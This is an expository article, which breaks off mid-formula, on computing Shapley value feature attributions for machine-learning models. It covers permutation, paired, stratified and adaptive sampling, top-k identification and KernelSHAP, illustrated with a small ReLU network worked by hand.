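# Sampling-based approximations to Shapley values and their link to DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

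## What a Shapley attribution is and why it is costly to compute

A Shapley attribution divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the features of the input. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953, in cooperative game theory, for splitting a group's winnings among its members. In a model, a feature's share is the average of what it adds to the prediction over every possible set of the other features. The number of those sets doubles with each extra feature, so people almost always use an approximation past twenty or thirty features.

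A Shapley attribution is one kind of feature attribution. For a model that takes in d numbers and returns one, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define an attribution as a list of d numbers that distributes credit or blame for the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of a woman travelling third class on the Titanic. The prior chance of survival was 32%, and a simple classifier gave her 67%. In the attribution, only her sex raises the prediction, while her third-class ticket lowers it and being an adult lowers it slightly. Her record is the explicand, the input whose prediction needs explaining.

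Hiding one feature at a time and measuring how far the prediction moves can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the expression 1 OR 1. Hiding either 1 leaves the result at 1, so both inputs score zero, although together they determine the result. Their effect appears only when both are hidden. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore considered every subset of features, which leads to Shapley's rule.

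### Players, coalitions and the formula

Shapley's setting has a set N of d players. A coalition S is any subset of them, and a value function v gives each coalition a number, the amount its members would earn on their own. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, picture a company whose profit depends on which employees come in that day. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the extra profit when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It usually depends on who is there already, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of it over all coalitions that lack i:

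$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weight on a coalition S is the probability that, when the d players arrive one at a time in a random order, player i arrives to find exactly the members of S already there. Of the d! possible orders, |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! have the members of S arriving first, then i, then everyone else. Player i is equally likely to arrive in any position, so each coalition size from 0 to d − 1 gets a total weight of 1/d, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With ten players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while each of the 126 coalitions of four that exclude i has a weight of 1/1260.

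Four axioms leave room for no other formula:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole amount to be divided.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's shares in each.

Sarpong and Commey give the core of the uniqueness argument. Any game is a weighted sum of simple games, in each of which a fixed team earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, the dummy axiom gives players outside the team nothing, while symmetry and efficiency split the 1 equally among its members. Additivity then uniquely determines the shares in the original game.

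Other sets of axioms lead to the same formula. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, Shapley used only three because his version of efficiency already implied that players who add nothing receive nothing. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces the other axioms with strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if the player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same.

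Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Young's version into machine learning. They introduced SHAP, the name most practitioners use for these attributions, and renamed efficiency "local accuracy" and strong monotonicity "consistency". They added a condition, missingness, under which an absent feature gets zero. They also argued, wrongly, that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample: the product of three features, all equal to 1 in the explicand and almost always 0 otherwise. A rule that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with what it adds gives the last feature everything and the first two nothing. This rule meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, so symmetry must be required as well for the Shapley values to be the only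 solution.

### Turning a model into a game

To treat a model as a game, we have to choose values for the missing features. A network with three inputs always takes three numbers, so it cannot be run on features 1 and 3 alone. There are three common ways to fill in the missing values.

The simplest way to represent absent features is to give them values from a baseline, a reference input x′. The baseline Shapley value uses the value function v(S) = f(x_S; x′_rest), which is the model's output when the features in S take the explicand's values and the rest take the baseline's. Its weakness is that the attributions depend on the choice of baseline. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of height, weight and gender and a baseline of all zeros. If male is coded as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of zero, but if male is coded as 1 and the coefficients are changed to keep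 every prediction the same, his gender gets an attribution of −10.

Using a background distribution of many baselines, often rows from the training data, reduces this dependence. Here v(S) is the average output over those baselines, and the resulting Shapley values are called interventional (or marginal). They equal the average of the baseline Shapley values over the same baselines. The third option, the conditional approach, draws the absent features from their distribution given the present ones, so that v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. If the explicand's height is present and weight is absent, the replacement weights come only from people of about that height.

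The choice matters most when features are correlated. In the conditional game, a present feature carries information about the absent ones, so features outside the model's formula can receive credit. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a case where the model is y² and a second feature, x, still receives half the credit, 11.25 out of 22.5. In their linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no role but received nonzero conditional attributions. This breaks no axiom, since the dummy axiom applies to v, and knowing x changes the conditional expectation. Chen and colleagues consider this useful when an auditor wants to know whether a model relies on a protected trait through its correlates. Baseline and interventional values describe what the function does with its own inputs, but computing them requires running the model on hybrids that may be absurd, such as one person's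 weight with another's body mass index. Conditional values require an estimate of the conditional distributions, which can rarely be determined from the data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but assumed independent features to compute it, which makes it equivalent to the interventional version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but the common sampling methods and the fast methods for neural networks mostly approximate baseline and interventional values.

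### A small network worked by hand

Take the smallest network in which anything interesting happens, a single unit with three inputs:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$$

ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In this example, the baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the explicand is (4, 2, 3). The prediction is 3 and the baseline prediction is 0, so there are 3 units to divide among the features. Each coalition requires one hybrid input and one run of the model.

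| Coalition | Hybrid input | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 3) | 0 |
| 1, 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 6 |
| 1, 3 | (4, 0, 3) | 1 |
| 2, 3 | (0, 2, 3) | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (4, 2, 3) | 3 |

With three features the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Feature 1 adds 4 to the empty coalition, 4 to feature 2, 1 to feature 3 and 3 to the pair of them. The other two features go the same way:

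$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13(4) + \tfrac16(4) + \tfrac16(1) + \tfrac13(3) = \tfrac{19}{6}$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac13(2) + \tfrac16(2) + \tfrac16(0) + \tfrac13(2) = \tfrac{10}{6}$$

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac13(0) + \tfrac16(-3) + \tfrac16(-2) + \tfrac13(-3) = -\tfrac{11}{6}$$

The three attributions add up to 18/6 = 3, as efficiency requires. Feature 3 enters the sum with a value of −3 but gets only about −1.83, because the ReLU keeps the output from falling below zero. Feature 3 therefore subtracts nothing on its own and only 2 when it is added to feature 2 alone.

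The team argument for uniqueness also gives these numbers, using a method similar to the one by which Štrumbelj and Kononenko first reached the formula. The table is the sum of five simple games: 4 for feature 1 alone, 2 for feature 2 alone, −3 for features 1 and 3 together, −2 for features 2 and 3 together, and 2 for all three. If each amount is split equally within its team, feature 1 gets 4 − 3/2 + 2/3 = 19/6, as before. The negative entries are interactions, and the division would be trivial without them.

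### Why the exact answer is out of reach

Three features took eight runs of the model. With d features there are 2^d coalitions, so 10 features need 1,024 runs and 30 features need about 1.07 billion. Chen and colleagues test their estimators on several datasets, including a health survey with 79 features, which would need about 6 × 10²³ runs. At a million runs a second, the computation would take about a millisecond for 10 features, 18 minutes for 30 and 19 billion years for 79. With a background distribution of 100 baselines, every coalition needs 100 runs, so the 30-feature computation would take about 30 hours.

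Faster hardware raises the limit by only a few features, and an efficient algorithm that works for every network is unlikely to exist. For neural networks in general, the exact problem is #P-hard, which computer scientists regard as harder still than NP-hard. Particular networks can be easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) avoids enumerating every coalition. It fixes a few features as present or absent, leaves the rest open, and computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's output over the whole block of remaining coalitions. Where the bounds are too far apart, it splits the block and tries again. On tabular data with a background of 100 rows, plain enumeration ran out of memory beyond 2²⁰ coalitions, while this method computed exact values at 2²⁵ in a little over five minutes. At 2³⁰ it produced only bounds within its ten-minute limit, but they were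 tight to within 1% of the network's output. It also computed exact values for one image of a handwritten digit, divided into 64 patches, in 34 seconds. That image has 2⁶⁴ coalitions, but the value function was constant across many of them, which may not hold for other images.

Two kinds of model have exact Shapley values that are fast to compute. In a linear model with coefficients β, adding feature i to any coalition changes the output by β_i(x_i − x′_i), so that amount is its Shapley value. With a background distribution, the feature's background mean replaces x′_i. Without the ReLU, the small network above has Shapley values 4, 2 and −3, which still add up to 3 because the two models agree at the baseline and the explicand. The models differ only on the coalitions {3} and {2, 3}, where the linear sum is negative, and this is why feature 3 gets −3 in the linear model and −11/6 in the original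 network.

Decision trees are the other exception. Whether an input reaches a given leaf depends only on the features along the path to it, so an algorithm can compute each leaf's part of the Shapley values separately and add the parts. Interventional TreeSHAP does this in time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of baselines. For an ensemble, it adds the results across trees, as additivity allows. Trees are therefore convenient for testing sampling methods. Chen and colleagues used TreeSHAP's exact values to measure the error of these methods on models with hundreds of features.

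### Measuring the error of an approximation

An approximate method can miss the exact value φ_i in two ways. Suppose it returns an estimate φ̂_i that may differ from run to run, and write E for the average over runs. The bias is E[φ̂_i] − φ_i, the part of the error that stays however often one repeats the run and averages. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own mean, E[(φ̂_i − E[φ̂_i])²]. The mean squared error counts both:

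$$E\bigl[(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2\bigr] = \bigl(E[\hat\phi_i] - \phi_i\bigr)^2 + E\bigl[(\hat\phi_i - E[\hat\phi_i])^2\bigr]$$

This is because the error is the sum of two differences, the estimate minus its mean and that mean minus the true value. Squaring the sum gives a cross term that averages to zero.

In the small network, the exact value for feature 1 is 19/6. A method that always returned 4 would have no variance and a bias of 5/6, giving a mean squared error of 25/36, or about 0.69. A method that returned 19/6 plus or minus 1 on a coin toss would have no bias but a variance of 1, giving a mean squared error of 1. Averaging two independent runs of the coin-toss method lowers its error to 0.5, and averaging more runs brings it closer to zero, while the first method's error stays at 0.69. Bias also depends on which value is being estimated, so an estimate with no bias for the interventional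 value may have a large bias for the conditional one.

There are two ways to avoid computing the exponential sum. The first is to evaluate the model on a random sample of coalitions and estimate the average from those. This works for any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues find that such estimators are generally unbiased, so their error is mostly variance, which more model runs reduce. The second is to use the network's internal structure, as DeepLIFT does by passing differences from the baseline backwards through the layers. DeepLIFT needs only a few passes through the network, but it is generally biased, and repeating the calculation gives the same result. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along the straight line from baseline to explicand, also needs access to the network's internals. Sundararajan and Najmi trace it to a different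 extension of Shapley's rule, which allows players to participate partially, so even an exact computation of it can differ from the baseline Shapley value.

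## Averaging over random orders of the features

Because the weights in Shapley's formula are probabilities over random arrival orders, the Shapley value is also a plain average over all d! orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi))\bigr]$$

Here π is an order of the features and P_i(π) is the set of features that come before i in it. This makes exact computation harder, because 79 features have about 6 × 10²³ coalitions but about 9 × 10¹¹⁶ orders. But every order has equal weight, so averaging over a random sample of orders estimates the Shapley value, just as a poll of random voters estimates an average over the electorate.

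The method built on this formula is permutation sampling. For a baseline Shapley value it goes as follows:

1. Draw an order of the d features at random, with all orders equally likely.
2. Run the model on the baseline.
3. Switch the features one by one, in the drawn order, from their baseline values to the explicand's, and run the model after each switch.
4. Credit each feature with the change in the output at its own switch.
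5. Repeat for m orders and average each feature's credits.

Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, proposed the method for cooperative games in general, and later papers often call it ApproShapley. The calculation is polynomial because, for a fixed number of orders, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of players instead of doubling with each one. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, mention that Mann and Shapley had earlier used simulation for voting games.

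In the small ReLU network, suppose the drawn order is 2, 3, 1. The output starts at 0, rises to 2 when feature 2 takes its value, falls back to 0 when feature 3 does, and ends at 3 when feature 1 does. The credits are therefore 2 for feature 2, −2 for feature 3 and 3 for feature 1. All six orders together give:

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
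| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The columns average to 19/6, 10/6 and −11/6, the exact Shapley values. Every row adds up to 3 because the changes in prediction along any order sum to the explicand's prediction minus the baseline prediction. Efficiency therefore holds after a single order, even if the individual estimates are still poor.

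The proof that the estimator is unbiased takes two lines. Write Δ_i(π) for feature i's credit in order π. Every order has probability 1/d!, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$E[\Delta_i(\pi)] = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Delta_i(\pi) = \phi_i$$

$$E[\hat\phi_i] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}E[\Delta_i(\pi_j)] = \phi_i$$

The second line does not require the orders to be independent, which allows for better ways of choosing them. The argument also holds for a random baseline. To estimate an interventional value, we can draw a new baseline with each order instead of averaging over the whole background distribution. The estimate stays unbiased, but differences between baselines add to its variance.

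### One order for all features, or separate orders for each

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the all-orders formula to explaining classifiers a year after Castro and colleagues published the sampling algorithm, and they credit them for it. Their method, IME (Interactions-based Method for Explanation), samples for one feature at a time. For feature i, it draws a random order, uses only the features that come before i, and runs the model twice, once without i and once with it.

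Going through a whole order takes fewer model runs than IME because each intermediate output is used twice, as the "after" of one feature and the "before" of the next. With d features, the first order takes d + 1 runs and each later one takes d − 1, because all orders share the empty and the full coalition. For 79 features, one more contribution for every feature therefore takes 78 runs, while IME needs 156 on average, even if it also stores the two shared outputs.

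IME also loses efficiency, since its estimates for different features come from unrelated orders and need not add up to the right total. Chen and colleagues describe a simple repair, which is to split the gap evenly among the features. If IME returns 3.4, 1.5 and −1.6 for the ReLU network, the estimates add up to 3.3 instead of 3, so each drops by 0.1. The summed squared error falls from 0.137 to 0.107, although the estimate for feature 2 gets worse. The correction never increases the summed squared error, because it moves the estimates to the nearest point with the right sum, and the true values have that sum too.

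IME needs twice as many model evaluations, but it can give some features more samples than others. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the variance of the sampled contributions differs between features.

### How many orders are enough

Let σ_i² be the variance of feature i's contribution over all orders. The average of m independent draws has variance σ_i²/m and standard error σ_i/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the ReLU network, feature 1's contributions of 4, 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3 have a variance of 41/36, or about 1.14, so a standard error of 0.1 takes about 114 orders. The same standard error takes 56 orders for feature 2, which has a variance of 20/36, and 181 for feature 3, which has a variance of 65/36. The three variances sum to 3.5, so the total expected squared error across the features is 3.5/m after m orders.

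In a real problem σ_i is unknown, but the sampled contributions supply an estimate s_i. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws is approximately normal, which gives the usual 95% interval:

$$\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

For feature 1, 114 orders give an interval of about 0.2 on either side.

Castro and colleagues used an interval of this kind. Maleki and colleagues objected to it because the theorem describes what happens as the sample grows without limit. A finite sample has an additional error, whose size depends on the unknown distribution of the contributions. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, checked how much this error matters in a game with four players whose value is an exponential function of a weighted sum. They repeated the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, starting at 256 pairs of orders, and the observed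 spread was very close to the theoretical one. A similar game with ten players gave the same result.

Those games are smooth, and the objection is stronger when a feature rarely matters but has a large effect when it does. Take a model with 100 features that outputs 1 when all of them are present and 0 otherwise. A feature contributes 1 if it comes last in the order and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.01. In a sample of 50 orders, there is a 60% chance that a given feature never comes last. The estimate and s_i are then both 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point that is not the true value.

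Maleki and colleagues offered two bounds that hold for any finite sample. Suppose the goal is an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives a sufficient number of orders, m ≥ σ²/(δε²). If only the range r is known, meaning the gap between the feature's largest and smallest possible contributions, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$m \ge \frac{r^2\,\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

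This second bound assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. It does require independent draws and a range that is known in advance, and the range seen in a sample can only be too small. Feature 1's contributions lie between 1 and 4, so r = 3. For an error below 0.2, the three methods ask for these numbers of orders:

| Method | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 110 | 189 |
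| Hoeffding, range known | 415 | 597 |
| Chebyshev, variance known | 570 | 2,848 |

The guarantee requires many runs of a real model. If the output is a probability, contributions lie between −1 and 1, so r = 2. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence then takes about 74,000 orders for a single feature. The same orders can serve all the features, but for the guarantee to cover 79 features at once, the simplest correction replaces δ with δ/79, which raises the number to about 161,000. At 78 runs per order, the total is about 12.6 million runs. This is far fewer than a full enumeration but far more than most users would need, since the bound has to cover the worst distribution with that range. Maleki and colleagues give another bound for features whose contributions range much more widely than their Shapley value. The error in this bound grows with the square root of r instead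 of r, but the bound contains unspecified constants, so it can't be used to calculate a sample size.

### Pairing an order with its reverse

Paired sampling, also called antithetic sampling, can lower the variance with little extra computation by using each sampled order together with its reverse. A feature that comes early in one order comes late in the other, so if its contribution shrinks as more features are present, a high value from one order tends to be averaged with a low value from the other.

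The six orders of the ReLU network's features form three pairs, each an order and its reverse. For feature 1, the order 1, 2, 3 gives 4 and its reverse gives 3, which average to 3.5. The order 1, 3, 2 and its reverse also average to 3.5, and the remaining pair, with contributions of 4 and 1, averages to 2.5. The variance of these three averages is 2/9, or about 0.22. The average over two independent orders takes the same computation but has a variance of 41/72, or about 0.57. A standard error of 0.1 takes 23 pairs, or 46 orders, instead of 114 independent orders.

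Pairing each order with its reverse can be worse than sampling orders independently. If a feature's contribution has variance σ² in a single order and covariance c with its contribution in the reverse, the average over the pair has variance (σ² + c)/2, compared with σ²/2 for two independent orders. Pairing is therefore worse when c is positive. This happens in a majority vote among three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. A feature contributes 1 only if it comes second, and a feature that comes second in an order also comes second in the reverse. Every feature therefore makes the same contribution in both orders, so half of the runs add no information.

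Suppose the value of a coalition is a sum of effects, one for each feature present and one for each pair of features present. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that averaging a feature's contribution in any one order with its contribution in the reverse order then gives its exact Shapley value. The documentation of the SHAP software had stated this in 2018, but they could find no proof in the literature.

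The argument is short. Let a_i be feature i's own effect and a_ik its interaction with feature k. Feature i collects a_i in both orders. It collects a_ik only when k is already present, which happens in exactly one of the two orders. The average over the pair is therefore

$$a_i + \tfrac12\sum_{k \ne i} a_{ik}$$

This does not depend on which order was drawn. It is also the Shapley value, which splits each interaction equally between its two members.

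The theorem does not cover the ReLU network, because the network's value function includes a term of 2 that appears only when all three features are present. Averaging over an order and its reverse removes the sampling error from every other term. The last feature in any order receives the whole 2, so this average gives 1 each to the first and last features and 0 to the middle one, whereas the correct share is 2/3 each. Because this is the only remaining error, the paired estimates of all three features have the same variance, 2/9, although their variances over single orders differ by a factor of more than three. Users can also compare two pairs of orders, and if the attributions differ, the model has an interaction among at least three features at that explicand.

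A partial version of the theorem applies to more models. If the features in a group interact only in pairs, and only with each other, one pair of orders gives their exact Shapley values, however the other features interact. Mayer and Wüthrich illustrate this with a five-player game in which the first two players form such a group. One pair of orders gave those two their exact values, −0.8153 and −0.1830. The other three interact in more complicated ways, and their estimates were still poor. The fourth player, for example, got 1.48 instead of 0.60. More generally, if a model is a sum of parts that share no features, even a single order gives each part's features the correct total. More sampling is needed only to divide that total within the part. IME lacks this property because it uses different orders for different features.

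Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply paired sampling to a network's neurons instead of its inputs. In *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, they use it to decide which neurons to remove from a type of network that learns a function on each connection. They compute exact Shapley values for layers with fewer than eight neurons, and for wider layers they sample orders of the neurons together with their reverses.

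### Stratified and adaptive sampling

Other methods lower the variance by concentrating runs where the uncertainty is. Stratified sampling does this within one feature. It groups the coalitions that the feature could join by size, samples each group separately, and averages the d results, since Shapley's formula gives every size the same total weight. This removes the part of simple random sampling's variance that comes from differences in the average contribution between sizes, leaving only the part that comes from differences within a size.

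In the ReLU network, feature 1 always contributes 4 to the empty coalition and 3 to the coalition of the other two features. Its contribution varies only for coalitions of one feature, since it adds 4 to feature 2 and 1 to feature 3. Dividing m samples equally among the three coalition sizes reduces the variance of the estimate from 1.14/m to 0.75/m. But one sample is enough for each of the sizes where the contribution is constant, and using m samples for coalitions of one feature then reduces the variance to 0.25/m. With this allocation, a standard error of 0.1 requires 27 sampled contributions instead of 114.

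The best allocation samples each size in proportion to its standard deviation. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that the variance under this allocation is never higher than that of permutation sampling. Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, who introduced permutation sampling, later tested the idea in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* and report gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% at best.

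The standard deviations are unknown at first, however, so some runs must be used to estimate them. Maleki and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a coalition's value lies between two fixed multiples of its size. The range of possible contributions then grows with the size k of the coalition being joined, and they allocate samples in proportion to (k + 1)^(2/3). In the ReLU network, 45% of feature 1's samples then go to the coalition of two, where the contribution never varies. The resulting variance, about 0.74/m, is hardly lower than with equal shares.

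Stratified sampling thus helps most when a feature's contribution depends on how many features are present, and little when it depends on which ones. It also needs many samples to start. With 79 features, there are 79 sizes for each, so taking one sample per size and feature requires 6,241 contributions. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) reduces this number by sampling the values of coalitions instead of differences between them. The value of a coalition S counts towards the "with" average of every feature in S and the "without" average of every other feature, so one run can inform all the estimates. With T runs and n features, the expected squared error is of order log n/(T − n log n) if the variance within each size stays bounded as n grows. The error bounds of earlier methods grew in proportion to n.

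*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) added adaptive sampling to IME. Adaptive sampling moves runs between features instead of between coalition sizes, giving more samples to features whose contributions vary more. The total squared error is smallest when the number of samples for feature i is proportional to σ_i, the standard deviation of its contributions. For d features and M sampled contributions in all, that error is (Σσ_i)²/M, compared with dΣσ_i²/M when every feature gets the same number of samples.

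In the ReLU network the two figures are 9.96/M and 10.5/M, a saving of 5%. This is too small to make up for giving up whole orders. For T runs of the model, permutation sampling has a total squared error of about 7/T and adaptive IME about 13/T. If we add 97 features that the network ignores, each order takes 99 runs, nearly all of which only confirm that a feature's contribution is zero, and the error of permutation sampling rises to about 350/T. Adaptive IME can drop the ignored features after a few samples each, so its error is about 20/T once T is large enough for those first samples not to matter.

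Chen and colleagues added 100 irrelevant features to a ten-feature model of diabetes progression. Convergence slowed for all the estimators, but least for the adaptive ones. Adaptive methods also converged fastest on a real dataset with 280 features. However, rare but large contributions can mislead adaptive methods, just as they make confidence intervals based on the normal distribution unreliable. If a feature's first twenty sampled contributions are all zero, its estimate appears to have converged, even if the twenty-first would have been large.

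### Finding only the most important features

Many users want to know only which few features matter most. For that purpose, the exact size of a small attribution is irrelevant, and so is an error that moves two attributions up or down together. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, treat the search for the k features with the highest Shapley values as a problem of its own. Whether feature i ranks above feature j depends on the difference between their estimates, and for contributions Δ_i and Δ_j drawn in the same round, the variance of that difference is

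$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_i - \Delta_j) = \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta_i, \Delta_j)$$

A positive covariance between two estimates therefore makes their ranking more reliable without making either estimate more accurate. Under permutation sampling, however, the covariances are negative on average, because the contributions in each order add up to a fixed total. When one feature gets more, the others together must get less.

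The alternative is Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS). Each round draws a coalition size uniformly from 0 to d, then a random coalition of that size. The algorithm runs the model on this coalition, then once more for each feature, with that feature removed if it was present or added if it was absent. A round takes d + 1 runs and gives every feature one contribution, measured against nearly the same coalition. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that these contributions also average to the Shapley values. In the ReLU network, the difference between the contributions of features 1 and 2 has a variance of 1.58 per random order and 0.92 per CMCS round.

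The experiments used ten games with 10 to 20 features, small enough to compute the exact values for comparison. Some games divided a single prediction among the features, and others divided a model's overall accuracy. CMCS and permutation sampling had almost the same squared error, as expected from the theory, but CMCS was clearly better at picking the top features. Two refinements of CMCS use most of the runs to compare pairs of features whose order is still in doubt, one currently in the top k and one outside it. At larger budgets, they halved the error again. With k = 3, they mostly matched KernelSHAP, which estimates the values by regression, but a stratified method that samples coalition values beat them in the games that divided overall accuracy.

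Kolpaczki and colleagues also measured how many runs the algorithms need to guarantee, with 99% probability, that no feature in the chosen five falls more than 0.0005 below the true fifth-highest value and no feature left out exceeds it by more than that. One of the two refinements needed the fewest runs in every game. For a credit dataset with 20 features, it took about 16,400 runs, while full enumeration would take more than a million. In six of the ten games, however, even the best algorithm used more runs than there are coalitions. For a sentiment classifier with 14 features, it took about 447,000 runs, although 16,384 would have given every Shapley value exactly. A looser tolerance would lower these counts, and the algorithms are worth using mainly for models with too many features for full enumeration.

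These tests rank features by signed value. In the ReLU network, the top two features would be 1 and 2, with attributions of 3.17 and 1.67, even though feature 3 has a larger effect on the prediction than feature 2, at −1.83. Kolpaczki and colleagues leave finding the largest attributions regardless of sign to future work.

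## Fitting a regression to sampled coalitions: KernelSHAP and its successors

In permutation sampling, each run of the model affects the estimates of at most two features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper as the name SHAP, uses each run to estimate the values of all features. It samples coalitions, runs the model on each one and fits an additive formula to the outputs by least squares. The coefficients of the formula are the estimated Shapley values.

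### Shapley values as a least-squares fit

An additive formula predicts the value of a coalition as v(∅) plus one coefficient for each feature present. Most models have interactions, so no such formula matches all 2^d coalitions. The Shapley values are the coefficients that come closest in the following sense:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$$

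$$\mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)},\qquad s=|S|$$

The constraint is efficiency, and μ is the Shapley kernel. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 1/10 and a coalition of five has a weight of 1/700. The kernel is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the regression must fit both exactly.

Lundberg and Lee derived this regression from LIME, an explanation method that also fits a linear formula to a model's outputs on altered inputs but uses weights chosen by rule of thumb. They worked out which weights would give Shapley values. While preparing the paper, they found that econometricians already had an equivalent formulation.

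The proof starts by grouping the terms of Shapley's formula by coalition. If v(∅) = 0, which we can arrange by subtracting a constant, then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{v(S)}{s\binom{d}{s}}-\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{v(S)}{(d-s)\binom{d}{s}}$$

Each coalition's value appears in every feature's Shapley formula, with a plus sign if the feature is in the coalition and a minus sign if it is not, so one run of the model can be used in all d estimates.

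Now let r(S) be the residual, the gap between v(S) and the fitted formula, and let z_i be 1 if feature i is in S and 0 otherwise. At the minimum, moving a little credit from one feature to another cannot reduce the error. This gives one condition per feature:

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Bigl(z_i-\frac{s}{d}\Bigr)r(S)=0$$

For a member of S, μ(S)(z_i − s/d) is (d − 1)/d times 1/(s C(d,s)), where C(d,s) is the number of coalitions of size s. For a non-member, it is (d − 1)/d times −1/((d − s) C(d,s)). These are the weights in the grouped formula, up to a constant factor. Since r is zero on the empty and full coalitions, the condition means that every feature's Shapley value in the game r is zero. By additivity, v and the fitted formula have the same Shapley values, and the Shapley values of an additive formula are its coefficients.

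### The small network again

With three features, all six kernel weights equal 1/3, so the fit for the ReLU network is an ordinary least-squares problem. The attributions must sum to 3 because the network predicts 3 for the input and 0 for the baseline. The other six runs are easiest to follow in pairs, with each coalition next to its complement.

The run on {1} returns 4, which suggests φ₁ = 4. The run on {2, 3} returns 0, which suggests φ₂ + φ₃ = 0. Efficiency requires the three values to sum to 3, so this second run suggests φ₁ = 3. The best fit to both is φ₁ = 3.5. The runs on {2} and {1, 3} return 2 and 1, and both suggest φ₂ = 2. That makes φ₃ = 3 − 3.5 − 2 = −2.5, so the estimate from these four runs is (3.5, 2, −2.5).

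The last pair, {3} and {1, 2}, has values 0 and 6. These give estimates of 0 and −3 for φ₃, which average −1.5. The three targets of 3.5, 2 and −1.5 add up to 4, one more than the total. With equal weights, the fit subtracts 1/3 from each, which gives the exact Shapley values of 19/6, 10/6 and −11/6.

In larger problems, KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random with probability proportional to μ(S). The draws already reflect the kernel, so the regression weights the sampled coalitions equally.

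### Bias and variance

Permutation sampling is an average, so its bias and variance are easy to find. A regression is harder to analyse. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, wrote its solution in terms of two averages over n sampled coalitions, where z is the coalition as a list of zeros and ones:

$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n z_jz_j^{\top},\qquad \hat b=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n z_j\bigl(v(z_j)-v(\emptyset)\bigr)$$

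$$\hat\phi=\hat A^{-1}\Bigl(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\hat b-v(N)+v(\emptyset)}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\Bigr)$$

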